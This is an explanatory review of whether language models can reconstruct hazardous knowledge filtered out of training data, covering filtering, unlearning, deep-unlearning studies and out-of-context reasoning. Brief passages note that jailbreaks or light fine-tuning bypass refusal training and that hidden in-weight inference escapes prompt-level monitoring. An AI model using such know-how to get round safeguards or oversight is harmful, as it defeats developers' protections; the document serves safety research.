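# Whether AI models can reconstruct knowledge withheld from their training data

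## Removing a subject from training data, and what is claimed for the result

Data filtering means removing text about a subject from an AI model's training data so that the model never learns that subject. Developers use it mainly to withhold knowledge that could help someone do serious harm, for instance with biological or chemical weapons. The practice assumes that a model does not know a subject it has never read about. This may be wrong, because the general biology, chemistry and computer code left in the training data overlap with the removed text and may imply some of it. Reconstruction means inferring withheld knowledge from the text that remains.

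### How a language model comes to know things

A language model is a program that predicts text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token in a passage a probability. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them. During training, an algorithm feeds the model real text, compares each prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. Nobody enters facts one by one. The model predicts the word after "The capital of France is" better when its weights somehow encode the answer, so training on billions or trillions of tokens leaves the weights holding many facts, along with general skills such as grammar and arithmetic. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody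 can find and delete a single training example in a model's weights the way one deletes an entry from a database.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages of training. In pretraining, developers train the model on a very large and varied collection of text for weeks or months, which produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. In fine-tuning, they train that model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as medical scans for a model that will assist radiologists, or sample conversations for a chatbot.

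Fine-tuning can also teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and it costs a developer much less than retraining the model from scratch on different data. But the knowledge stays in the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove later. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, relays the argument that safety fine-tuning often forms a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. Users can get past the wrapper with a jailbreak (a prompt written to defeat the refusal training) or, if they have the weights, with a little fine-tuning.

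Filtering acts earlier, by removing a subject from the training data. The non-profit laboratory EleutherAI argues in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that even a fully jailbroken model is unlikely to help with a task it knows nothing about.

### How developers filter

Removing a subject requires finding the relevant documents among hundreds of millions. A keyword list takes the least computation. In *Deep Ignorance*, the research paper behind the blog post, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compiled about 6,000 terms typical of writing on biological threats and let through any document that contained fewer than two of them, which was roughly nine documents in ten. A harmless school textbook may mention pathogens many times, so the second stage used a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples to estimate how likely a document is to belong to the unwanted subject. The whole procedure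 used less than one percent of the computation that training took. In the stricter of their two versions, they dropped the classifier and removed every document that the keywords caught, about 8 percent of the pretraining set, because they preferred losing harmless text to letting relevant text through.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran a classifier over all the training data and removed every document that scored above a threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more of the subject but also more harmless material.

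Filtering can also target individual tokens and keep the rest of the document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tests two ways of doing this, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. One replaces each medical token with a blank marker. The other, loss masking, leaves the token visible as context but never trains the model to predict it. Rathi and Radford caution that a model trained with loss masking may still form some internal representation of the medical words it reads, so "never exposed" describes the first kind of model more accurately than the second.

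After filtering, the developers train a new model from random weights. The removed subject is the withheld domain, and everything left is the retained data. Adjacent data are retained data on subjects closely related to the withheld domain, as biology is to medicine. A model trained only on retained data is a never-exposed model.

Researchers usually train a second model on the unfiltered collection for comparison. The two models must match in everything else, including the amount of training text, so Chen and colleagues drew replacement documents from a larger pool, and O'Brien and colleagues used a little of the retained text twice when training their filtered models. Any remaining difference between the two models is then due to the missing documents.

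The cost of training such pairs limits their size. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Rathi and Radford's largest models have 1.8 billion weights, and those trained by O'Brien and colleagues have 6.9 billion. Both are small by commercial standards.

### Measuring what a model does not know

Prediction loss is the most direct measure. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of one half after "The capital of France is", its loss on that token is 0.69 nats. If the probability is one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6 nats. Researchers average this loss over a whole body of text. If the average loss on medical articles rises by 0.1 nats, the geometric mean of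 the probabilities the model gives to the correct next tokens has fallen by about 10 percent.

Loss is a convenient measure for small models that would fail any exam, but it is biased here because loss masking interferes with it directly. Rathi and Radford therefore also gave their largest models exam questions.

Blind guessing scores 25 percent on a multiple-choice test with four options, so only the margin above 25 counts as evidence of knowledge. Shortcuts can also raise the score. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP-Bio, a public set of questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. A cloze, or fill-in, test prevents some of these shortcuts because the model never sees the options side by side. The examiner takes a prompt such as "The hormone that lowers blood sugar is" and separately measures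 the probability the model assigns to "insulin", "adrenaline" and the other candidates, corrected for length. The candidate with the highest score counts as the model's answer.

These tests all depend on the model's output, whereas a linear probe uses its activations, the lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes text. The probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of these numbers and compares it with a cutoff. One task in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) is spam detection, where researchers fit the weights on activations from emails already labelled as spam or legitimate, then apply the probe to new emails. A probe may pick up information that the model holds but does not state. However, it also learns from its labelled examples, so if a probe for a withheld subject succeeds, researchers need a comparison to show that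 the information came from the model.

### Why the never-exposed model became the reference

The idea of a never-exposed model as a yardstick comes largely from machine unlearning, the attempt to make an already trained model forget something. Unlearning needs a definition of success, and Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the standard one. Call the full training data D and the part to forget F, and let R be what remains of D without F. Training involves chance, so the same data can yield slightly different models; the definition therefore compares distributions of models. An unlearning method succeeds if

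distance(models after unlearning, models trained from scratch on R) ≤ τ,

where τ is a small tolerance and the distance may concern either the weights or the behaviour. Retraining on R is usually far too expensive to do in practice, as *Nullify* (2026) notes while still calling it the gold standard. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) gives the same label to its own models trained on filtered data.

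The reasoning behind the label is that when a model has learned a subject and further training has suppressed it, a wrong answer is ambiguous. The knowledge may be gone, or it may be intact but blocked. Yoon and colleagues propose distinguishing the two cases by fine-tuning both the unlearned model and the retrained one on harmless material. If the forgotten knowledge returns only in the unlearned model, it had been there all along. O'Brien and colleagues made a similar comparison using ordinary encyclopedia text. The text quickly revived biological knowledge in a model treated with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject, but not in the filtered models. The subject had not been suppressed in the filtered models, so there should have been nothing to revive.

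This is good evidence that filtered models are not concealing what they were never taught. It does not prove that they are ignorant of the subject, because the formal definition covers only the influence of F, not what a model can learn from R. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that a retrained model may still answer questions about the deleted material if the same information appears elsewhere in the retained data, and that a correctly unlearned model should then answer them too. The retrained model can therefore serve as a reference for "trained without these documents", but using it as a reference for "does not know this subject" requires a further argument.

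### From absent documents to absent capability

Written out, the argument has three parts:

1. The training data contain no documents about the subject.
2. So the model has no knowledge of the subject.
3. So the model lacks the capability that the knowledge would give it.

Each of these inferences can fail. Removing the documents does not remove the knowledge if the retained data teach the subject indirectly. Bogen and colleagues object to the phrase "gold standard" because retraining removes only what someone can point to in the data and leaves patterns spread across the rest. They argue that an image generator trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman might still produce something very like him by generalizing from the remaining data. There is some experimental support from image models. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that a generator trained on no images labelled unsafe still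 produced unsafe output about 17 percent of the time, and argues that this floor is not an artifact of the safety filter.

Removing a model's knowledge of a subject does not remove a capability if the model can do the task with other resources. Chen and colleagues raise this problem with their own method. They note that general scientific ability serves both legitimate and malicious users, and they leave open how far removing selected documents can limit harmful uses of it.

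*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known version of the worry about the first step. Even if a developer deletes every explicit statement of a hazardous fact, implicit evidence may remain scattered through ordinary documents, such as descriptions of standard laboratory protocols, and a model might piece the fact together during training. A human reviewer would have no reason to remove any of these documents, because none would look suspicious on its own. In the paper's harmless example, a model trained only on distances between an unnamed city and other cities could say that the city was Paris. Casper and colleagues list whether anything similar happens with dangerous knowledge and realistic filters among the field's open problems.

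Missing knowledge could come back by four routes. Medicine, with biology left in the retained data, supplies an illustration for most of them.

- Inference during training is the route that Treutlein and colleagues describe. Many retained documents each carry a weak hint, and training combines the hints into a fact that no document states. The fact is then in the weights before anyone asks about it, which breaks the step from documents to knowledge.
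- Chaining of known facts happens when a question arrives. One biology text names the gland that makes a hormone and another describes what the hormone does; a model asked what follows when the gland fails may join the two without writing down any steps. This route sits on the border between the two steps, since the weights hold the parts of the answer and perhaps never the answer itself.
- Transfer of general skill needs no medical fact at all. A model that has learned to read statistics in economics papers may interpret the results of a drug trial, and the step from knowledge to capability breaks.
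- Explicit reasoning at the time of use also breaks that second step. Many current models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer, and such a model might work its way from general physiology to a clinical conclusion that it has never read.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that a model trained without a capability may still acquire it through online retrieval. The model then gets the missing knowledge from an outside source and does not have to reconstruct it.

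A filter's own errors produce results that look much like reconstruction. *DETER* (2026), a study of ways to suppress a subject during pretraining, points out that the model learns in the ordinary way from missed documents, which are texts from the withheld domain that the filter failed to remove. In that case the argument fails because its first line is false, not because of either "so". A better filter reduces missed documents, but reconstruction works from text that the filter was right to keep. The only way to prevent it through the data is to remove adjacent material that the developer wanted the model to learn.

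Telling the two apart can be hard even with a harmless subject. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English documents in 2019 but which still learned some basic French. The English pages contained occasional French phrases, such as one writer's remark, "Je ne suis pas un imbecile".

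## Which missing knowledge the remaining documents determine

The remaining documents limit what any model can reconstruct, however capable it is. Some missing facts follow from these documents, but the documents contain no information about others. Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty, can measure how much the documents reveal about a missing fact.

### Counting the missing bits

Let F be the withheld knowledge and R the retained data. The entropy H(F) is a reader's uncertainty about F before reading anything. Its unit is the bit: one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities, and each further bit doubles the number of possibilities. H(F|R) is the uncertainty that remains once the reader has studied all of R. The difference, known as mutual information, is how much the reader learns about F from R:

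I(F;R) = H(F) − H(F|R)

Filtering out the documents that state F directly does not change I(F;R), the information about F in the remaining documents R, because R contains none of the deleted documents. A reader who could once look F up now has uncertainty H(F|R) about it. This is less than H(F) unless R contains no information about F.

Suppose the withheld knowledge is a recipe for dyeing wool with four steps: choosing a mineral salt to fix the dye, setting the temperature of the bath, timing the soak, and rinsing. With eight equally likely options per step, there are 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 possible recipes, so H(F) is 12 bits. The filter removes every dyeing manual but leaves general books on chemistry and textiles, which a careful reader can use to rule out all but two options at each step. That leaves 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 recipes, or 4 bits. I(F;R) is therefore 8 bits, so the remaining documents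 provide two thirds of the information in the recipe even though none of them contains it.

Further reasoning cannot identify the right recipe among the 16, because the retained books are equally consistent with all of them. The last 4 bits have to come from an experiment or a missed document, and one overlooked manual supplies all 4. A dyer who can only check whether the finished wool holds its colour may need as many as 15 trials, while one who can check each step separately needs four. Without the general books, the first dyer might need 4,095 trials and the second 28.

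Retained texts can also make one option more likely without ruling out the others. If they make one of the two remaining options 90 percent likely at each step, the uncertainty about the whole recipe drops from 4 bits to about 1.9, and the best single guess is right 66 percent of the time.

These figures are for an ideal reader with unlimited time. The product of two very large prime numbers fully determines the two primes, so the remaining uncertainty is zero bits, but finding them may still take longer than anyone can wait. By a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, a model trained only on R cannot contain more information about F than R does, unless someone adds information through prompts, tools or later training. It may contain far less. How much models actually extract, in training or when asked, has to be measured by experiment.

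The standard definition of unlearning does not include I(F;R). *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) points out that retraining without the deleted records is a reasonable privacy goal only if those records share little information with the rest, and that traditional definitions implicitly assume this. The assumption is plausible for one person's records among millions, but much less so for a branch of science whose principles also appear in textbooks in neighbouring fields. Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025) report in *Distributional Unlearning* that deleting individual items from an unwanted subject often leaves enough signal for a model trained on the remainder to recover it. They instead look for the smallest deletion that moves the data statistically far from the unwanted subject while keeping it close to the wanted one.

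*Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) argues that unlearning should leave the shared information in the model. That makes sense for privacy, since the model would have learned this information even without the data of the person who asked for deletion. A developer who wants to withhold a dangerous subject has more reason to worry about it.

### What Mendeleev could and could not predict

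In 1871 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev described in detail an element that nobody had seen. He had arranged the known elements by atomic weight so that those with similar chemistry fell into the same group, and the place after aluminium in its group was empty. He called the missing element eka-aluminium and estimated its properties from those of its neighbours. Four years later the French chemist Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran found it in a zinc ore and named it gallium.

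| Property | Mendeleev's prediction | Gallium |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic weight | about 68 | 69.7 |
| Density (grams per cubic centimetre) | about 6 | 5.9 |
| Melting point | low | 29.8 °C |
| Atoms in the oxide | 2 of the element to 3 of oxygen | 2 to 3 |

Averaging the atomic weights of aluminium (27) and indium (115), the elements on either side of gallium's gap in the periodic table, gives 71, which is close to gallium's atomic weight. Mendeleev's inference from the neighbouring elements was also more accurate than the first measurement of gallium's density. Lecoq de Boisbaudran measured 4.7, Mendeleev wrote that the figure should be about 5.9, and a purer sample confirmed Mendeleev's figure.

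Mendeleev could not have predicted gallium's name. Lecoq de Boisbaudran took it from Gallia, the Latin word for France, and studying aluminium and indium would not have suggested that name or who would discover the element. The name is arbitrary knowledge, because the retained data contain almost no information about it, whereas gallium's density is derivable knowledge, because the retained data leave little uncertainty about it.

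Phone numbers are mostly arbitrary too. Bogen and colleagues note that a model may produce a particular phone number even after developers have removed every document containing it, because the model has learned the format of phone numbers. But seven unknown digits hold about 23 bits of information, and a model that produced the right ones by chance could not identify whose number it was.

A claim derived from the retained data can still be false. Mendeleev correctly predicted gallium, but he also predicted elements that do not exist, including one far lighter than hydrogen. A reader of his papers could not be sure which predictions were right until someone looked for the elements.

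Some knowledge never reaches the documents, because people acquire it through practice or measurement. The sociologist Harry Collins, in *The TEA Set* (1974), studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser. He found none that had succeeded using written sources alone; those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. Because such practical knowledge is not in the text, a filter cannot remove it and a model cannot recover it by reading more closely. As an example of knowledge that requires measurement, Bogen and colleagues note that a model can propose molecules as drugs, but finding out whether they are safe takes laboratory experiments and human trials.

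Practical knowledge, unlike arbitrary knowledge, can be recovered by experiment. A team with a workshop can learn to build the laser by trial and error, but no experiment on a lump of gallium will reveal its name. If a developer withholds details that only practice can teach, a model cannot infer them, but a user with enough equipment and patience could still find them.

### Two sets of papers that implied a treatment

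Much of what R implies may go unnoticed for years. The information scientist Don Swanson described a medical example in *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986). In people with Raynaud's, the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes tighten in the cold, and the skin turns white and numb. Medical researchers had reported that these patients' blood tended to be unusually viscous and that their platelets tended to clump easily. Diet researchers had reported that fish oil made blood less viscous, reduced platelet clumping and made blood vessels less prone to tighten.

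The two groups hardly cited each other, and Swanson found no publication proposing fish oil for Raynaud's. He combined their findings and proposed it himself. He used the term "undiscovered public knowledge" for conclusions that nobody has published even though all their premises are in print.

DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah tested the idea in *Fish-Oil Dietary Supplementation in Patients with Raynaud's Phenomenon* (1989), a controlled trial with 32 patients. Fish oil delayed the onset of symptoms in the cold for patients with primary Raynaud's, but it did not help those whose Raynaud's came from another disease. The published papers had led to a good hypothesis, but researchers needed a trial to find out which patients it held for.

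In 1985, a filter for documents about treating Raynaud's with fish oil would have removed nothing. Removing all writing on Raynaud's would have prevented the inference that fish oil might help, but only because half of the premises happened to be about Raynaud's. The case also suggests why implied conclusions can go unnoticed. A literature with 10,000 topics contains about 50 million pairs of topics, and somebody has to think of comparing the right two.

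### How far a deletion has to reach

Bogen and colleagues distinguish observed information, the text in a model's training data, from latent information, which is absent from that text but which someone can derive from patterns the model has learned. For example, if one text reports that Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday and another that Susan lives in Philadelphia, then Carlos will probably be in Philadelphia on Thursday. Deleting every statement that Carlos will be in Philadelphia would not prevent this deduction.

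Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, worked out how much else must be removed before a fact can no longer be deduced. They write each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and add general rules such as "if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then X's child is Y". The deductive closure of a set of facts is the result of repeatedly applying the rules and adding what they produce to the set, until nothing new appears. A method achieves "deep unlearning" of a fact if the deductive closure of the remaining facts does not contain it.

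In their example, the target is "Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross". Deleting that sentence is not enough if the collection still contains the facts that Camila is married to Xavier Ross and that Xavier is Wyatt's father, because the target can be deduced from them with the rule. Withholding the target also requires deleting at least one of those two facts. Either fact may itself be deducible from other documents, for instance from a text that names Xavier as the father of Wyatt's sister, and then those documents need deletions too.

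Wu and colleagues call a set of deletions minimal if it stops the target fact from being deduced and no smaller part of it would. They built a dataset of 100 fictitious people with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. Removing a single family relationship could require deleting more than ten facts. For more than half of the facts, they found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets, so there is usually more than one way to choose which supporting facts to delete. Finding the minimal set that best matches what a method has already removed can be computationally intractable, so they had to approximate it.

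They then trained four language models on the dataset and tried to remove 55 target facts, one at a time, with four unlearning methods. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to give the unwanted answer a lower probability, could delete the target alone with little loss of other facts. But no method removed at least 80 percent of a minimal set while preserving at least 80 percent of the other facts. The best result among those that removed enough of the set preserved 77 percent. Removing 80 percent is itself a lenient standard, because a minimal set is defined so that deleting only part of it leaves the target deducible.

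The four methods edit a trained model, so their failure does not show that filtering would fail. But the size of the minimal sets depends only on the facts and the rules, so anyone who filtered the training data would have to remove just as many statements.

People also make many inferences that strict rules don't cover. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano but still knows that it has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. These facts make it very likely, but not certain, that Mount Fuji is a volcano, because meteorites form craters too. Similarly, someone could guess that a person runs a company from reports of that person attending board meetings and signing executive decisions, with each report adding some evidence.

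To test whether unlearned facts could still be inferred from related ones, Wei and colleagues took 200 facts that each of two models knew and applied unlearning methods to them. They then questioned the models about related facts up to three links away from each target fact. A stronger language model received the related facts that survived, with the original model's confidence in each, and rated from 0 to 5 how well the target could be inferred from those facts alone. Measured this way, unlearning success was at least 20 percent lower in most settings than when only the target fact was tested, and more than 30 percent lower in over half of them. One of the better scores dropped from 0.72 to 0.52, where 1 means complete success. Facts the model was unsure of still contributed to the inference.

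Because the judge does the reasoning, the experiment is a fair test of what an able reader could infer from the surviving facts, whether or not the unlearned model would do so itself. The judge's ratings correlated strongly with those of three doctoral students on 50 of the targets, but some of the inferences are loose. In one case, the judge inferred that an architecture firm had created a building in Toronto because the firm was known for its work with the property company that owned the building. That is a reasonable guess, but the two facts don't establish it.

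Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, studied what is lost by deliberately breaking such chains. They used the Harry Potter novels, where Ron and Ginny Weasley can be identified as siblings from their parents' names. For each of two models, they chose the 100 facts with the most supporting chains. The 100 facts for Qwen3.5-27B had 3,197 chains in the team's reference graph of the books, about 32 per fact. They compared deleting the target fact alone, deleting it with every supporting fact they had found, and deleting it with a "minimum cut", the set of facts that, with the least loss, breaks every chain they had found.

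| Facts removed by gradient ascent | Qwen: supporting chains weakened (1 = fully) | Qwen: neighbouring answers unchanged | Gemma: supporting chains weakened (1 = fully) | Gemma: neighbouring answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.80 | 89% | 0.55 | 89% |
| Target and all supporting facts | 0.96 | 71% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Target and minimum cut | 0.93 | 75% | 0.69 | 91% |

The zero for Gemma4-31B-Base probably means the model was broken, since its score on a general reasoning test also fell to zero. The Qwen figures are a better guide to the side effects of deeper removal. Unlearning with the minimum cut disturbed about a quarter of the model's answers on neighbouring facts, compared with about a ninth when it removed only the targets.

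The chains are also hard to find. Wang and colleagues found 1,376 valid chains by questioning Gemma and examining its internal activity, whereas a search of the reference graph gave 2,794. As they raised the number of targets from 50 to 200 on Qwen, the average score for weakened chains fell from 0.99 to 0.73, which they attribute partly to chains the search had missed. A developer filtering for safety has no complete graph of biology to check for missed chains.

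Other researchers now build these chains into their tests. The benchmark *GONE* (2026), for example, includes two-step and three-step inferences. But connections between facts do not always protect them from unlearning. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) reports that well-connected facts were initially easier for models to recall, but were the least likely to survive a form of gradient ascent, in all eight combinations of subject and model tested. Its proposed explanation is that connected facts share weights, which are damaged most when unlearning repeatedly targets the group. With a second unlearning method, the well-connected facts kept an advantage, but a weaker one. Filtering does no such damage, because a model trained from scratch on R learns the surviving connections in the ordinary way.

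### Removing a whole subject

Unlearning studies mostly delete scattered facts, while a safety filter deletes a whole subject. This makes the deleted knowledge harder to reconstruct, because most of the facts that support a given target tend to belong to the same subject, so the filter deletes them too. If Wu and colleagues had removed all 400 family relationships, their rules would have had no facts left to apply to.

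The biographies would still have contained hints. To make the fictitious families realistic, the researchers gave most children their father's surname and a parent's birthplace, and set their years of birth a plausible interval after their mother's. Identifying one person's father among the 99 other people takes about 6.6 bits of information. If the surname, birthplace and year of birth narrow the field to four candidates, only 2 bits are still missing, even though the filter has removed every family relationship and no rule applies. How much of a filtered subject can be recovered therefore depends on how much evidence of this kind the remaining documents contain.

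Drawing the boundary is difficult for the same reason. Bogen and colleagues give a real case that parallels their Spiderman example. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, could still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because some people's own photographs in the training set showed the character. Whether those photographs count as missed documents or as legitimate retained data depends on how one defines the subject. Bogen and colleagues also observe that a high-school chemistry curriculum already contains enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, and that removing the whole curriculum to prevent this would probably be excessive.

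In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a hypothetical model that has the basic concepts of ears, eyes, a tail, being big, being striped and galloping. Something with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat; a big, striped cat is a tiger; and a big, striped animal that gallops is a zebra. A developer can delete the concept of a tiger, but has to keep "big" and "striped" or the model loses the zebra as well. A user can then describe a big, striped cat in the prompt, and the model can reason about tigers again. Shumailov and colleagues stress that this applies even to a model that was never trained on tigers. They did not test the argument experimentally.

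The more information the model is missing, the more the user has to supply. Six basic concepts allow 64 combinations, so specifying the one that makes a tiger takes at most 6 bits, which a few words can convey. Arbitrary knowledge can't be shortened this way. To restore the name "gallium" to a model whose training data never included it, someone would have to type the name.

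## Inferring an unstated fact from many training examples

A model may fail to work out a missing fact even when the remaining training documents determine it. When a model does infer the fact during training by combining weak hints in those documents, researchers call this inductive out-of-context reasoning. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) describes the wider class, out-of-context reasoning, as reaching a conclusion that takes real reasoning when none of that reasoning appears in the text the model reads or writes. Someone monitoring the prompts and answers would see only the conclusion.

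*Connecting the Dots*, the 2024 paper with the unnamed city, defines the inductive form. One procedure uses a hidden value, z, to generate training documents, none of which states z. A second uses z to generate questions that differ in form from the documents. The model trains on the documents, then answers the questions with no documents in its prompt and no written reasoning. It can do well only if training has put z, or something equivalent, into its weights.

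The withheld knowledge F is the previous section's z, and the documents R leave almost no uncertainty about it. A model that fails has therefore not learned something the data contained. Treutlein and colleagues built five such tasks and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on them. Both OpenAI models are now several generations old.

### Finding a city from its distances

The first task replaced the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with code names such as "City 50337". Each training document gave the distance or compass direction between a hidden city and a known city, for example that Santiago is 11,800 kilometres from City 50337. One distance puts the hidden city somewhere on a circle around the known one. A second circle crosses the first at two points, and a third usually shows which point is correct.

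Treutlein and colleagues added a random error of up to 200 kilometres to every distance. They also used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one, so that no document revealed its approximate location. The training set contained 25,225 documents, with 500 known cities for each hidden city and five wordings of each statement.

Ten GPT-3.5 models were trained on this data. For distant cities left out of the training set, their distance estimates were off by 283 kilometres on average. When asked directly which city a code name stood for, they answered correctly 56 percent of the time. They also had to pick a typical local dish from five options, four of them from neighbouring countries. They gave the right dish an average probability of 57 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing. That question requires a further step from the city to its country's food. Karmim, Martí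 and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* that models often fail at such steps when they cannot write them out.

The set-up made the task easier in two ways. Every prompt, in training and in testing, began with an explanation that a GPS company had given code numbers to cities around the world, so the model only had to choose among cities it already knew. The cities were also chosen to be famous. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even if the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell London from Paris but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city.

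In the Ankara case, the model's priors from pretraining outweighed the evidence. Withheld facts are probably more like Ankara than Paris, because filtering also removes the mentions that would have made them familiar.

### Functions, coins and parities

The other four tasks vary the kind of hidden value and the form of the evidence.

| Task | One training example | Hidden value | Number of examples |
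|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | The output of a function with a random name, for one input | The definitions of 19 functions | 96,000 |
| Coins | The result of one flip of a named coin | The biases of four coins | 6,000 |
| Mixture of Functions | Three inputs and outputs, with no function named | Which two of five functions produced the data | 6,000 |
| Parity Learning | Whether the sum of four to six variables is odd or even | The values, 0 or 1, of eight variables | 32,000 |

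In Functions, a document might show that "rkadzu", given 19, returns 6. After training, GPT-3.5 could write a correct definition for most of the simple functions, such as "divide by 3 and round down". It could also supply an input that would produce a given output, although training had only shown it how to go from input to output.

A model might tend to write "x + 14" regardless of which function the question was about. To measure this, Treutlein and colleagues also counted how often the models gave each definition when asked about the other functions. A model that picked one of the 19 definitions at random would be right about 5 percent of the time. For multiple-choice questions about the hidden cities, they compared the fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning.

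Results varied widely between functions. The models defined x − 1 correctly about 65 percent of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5, for which they often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3. They did even worse at applying one function to the output of another, beating the baseline by only 6 percent, even though the researchers had trained them on such combinations of other functions. The successes do not seem to depend on having seen the same function in pretraining, since in a second run with constants of up to about 1,000, the models could define functions as unusual as x + 883.

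The Coins task tests whether a model can pool weak, random evidence. Half of the models trained on data in which a coin landed heads 70 percent of the time, and the other half on data in which it landed heads 80 percent of the time. In 122 flips, a 70 percent bias gives about 85 heads and an 80 percent bias about 98, but each count typically varies by about five. Using 92 heads as the cutoff between the two biases therefore gives the wrong answer about one time in ten. No method can reach 90 percent accuracy with fewer than 122 flips, and each training document contained only one flip.

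When asked whether the bias was 0.7 or 0.8, every model favored 0.8. Those trained on the 0.8 coin favored it more strongly, and this difference correctly sorted 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models by the coin they had trained on. So the weights contained information about the bias, but a single model's answer would not have revealed it. The models also overestimated the bias in the training task itself, giving the 0.8 coin more than a 90 percent chance of heads.

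In the tasks described so far, a code name gives the model something to attach the hidden value to, but the Mixture of Functions task has no names. Each model trained on examples from two functions, drawn from a list of five, without being told that there were two. The models learned to produce the right outputs almost perfectly. When asked to pick the two functions from the list, they did better than the baseline but poorly. A model can thus use a regularity that it mostly cannot describe, and a test based only on descriptions will miss some of what it has learned.

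In Parity Learning, a statement that X1 + X2 + X3 + X4 is odd shows that one or three of these variables equal 1, but not which ones. Eight suitable statements would be enough to work out all eight variables' values by algebra. After training on 32,000 examples, GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It may have needed far fewer examples, since the researchers did not look for the smallest number that would work.

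### Training compared with reading the same examples

Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the training documents into the prompt of GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning and asked the same questions, again without letting it write out its reasoning. It did no better than the baseline on Locations, Coins and Parity Learning. On both function tasks it beat the baseline but did worse than the fine-tuned models. Going from 10 documents to 200 helped little or not at all. GPT-4o, a later model, did better on Locations, but still worse than the fine-tuned models.

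The comparison favours fine-tuning, which used thousands of examples. But ten distances are enough for a person with a globe and some string to find the city, so lack of information does not explain the failure on the cities. It is also unlikely that the fine-tuned models recalled memorised distances when asked and worked out the city from those, since GPT-3.5 could not do this even with the distances in its prompt. The fine-tuned models more probably inferred the city during training.

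GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave both models; they left out Functions because of the cost. On Locations, GPT-4 had also learned the training task better, with an average error of about 180 kilometres. On the other three, it was no better at the training task but still answered more of the indirect questions correctly. This suggests that stronger models infer more from the same data, but OpenAI has not published how the two models differ, and size may not be the cause. The researchers trained Meta's Llama 3 on parity alone. The version with 8 billion weights was better at stating the hidden values than the one with 70 billion, but the larger version was better at using them in some new programs.

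### How a hidden value gets into the weights

Evans suggests that part of the reasoning happens during training, as the model compresses the data. A model could store 5,000 distances and directions for City 50337 one by one, or it could store the single fact that City 50337 is Paris and derive the rest from geography it has already learned. The second solution takes up less of the model's capacity and gives better predictions for cities that have not yet appeared in training, so training tends to favour it. The model does not have to state the fact at any point in this process.

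Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked at what fine-tuning changes inside a model. They used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W as they were and trains a small add-on, the product of two thin matrices B and A. An input x to the layer then produces

Wx + BAx (with a scaling constant left out).

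Their add-on could have contributed up to 64 independent directions, depending on the text. But BAx pointed along nearly the same line for every token they examined, whether the text came from the training data or from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The fine-tuned add-on in effect added one fixed vector to the model's activations. Researchers call this a steering vector, because adding it pushes the model towards some concept. Wang and colleagues also trained such vectors directly, with no other change to the model, and these worked as well as LoRA or better. For the cities and functions, they added the vector only where the code name appeared.

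They propose that the model already represents the hidden concept and can use it, and that training only finds a way to activate it. Once "City 50337" activates the model's existing representation of Paris, the model can answer questions about the city's country and food without further learning. The learned vectors looked nothing like the obvious candidate, which is the difference between the activations for "Paris" and those for the code name. Repeated training runs also gave different vectors, so several directions apparently activate the same concept.

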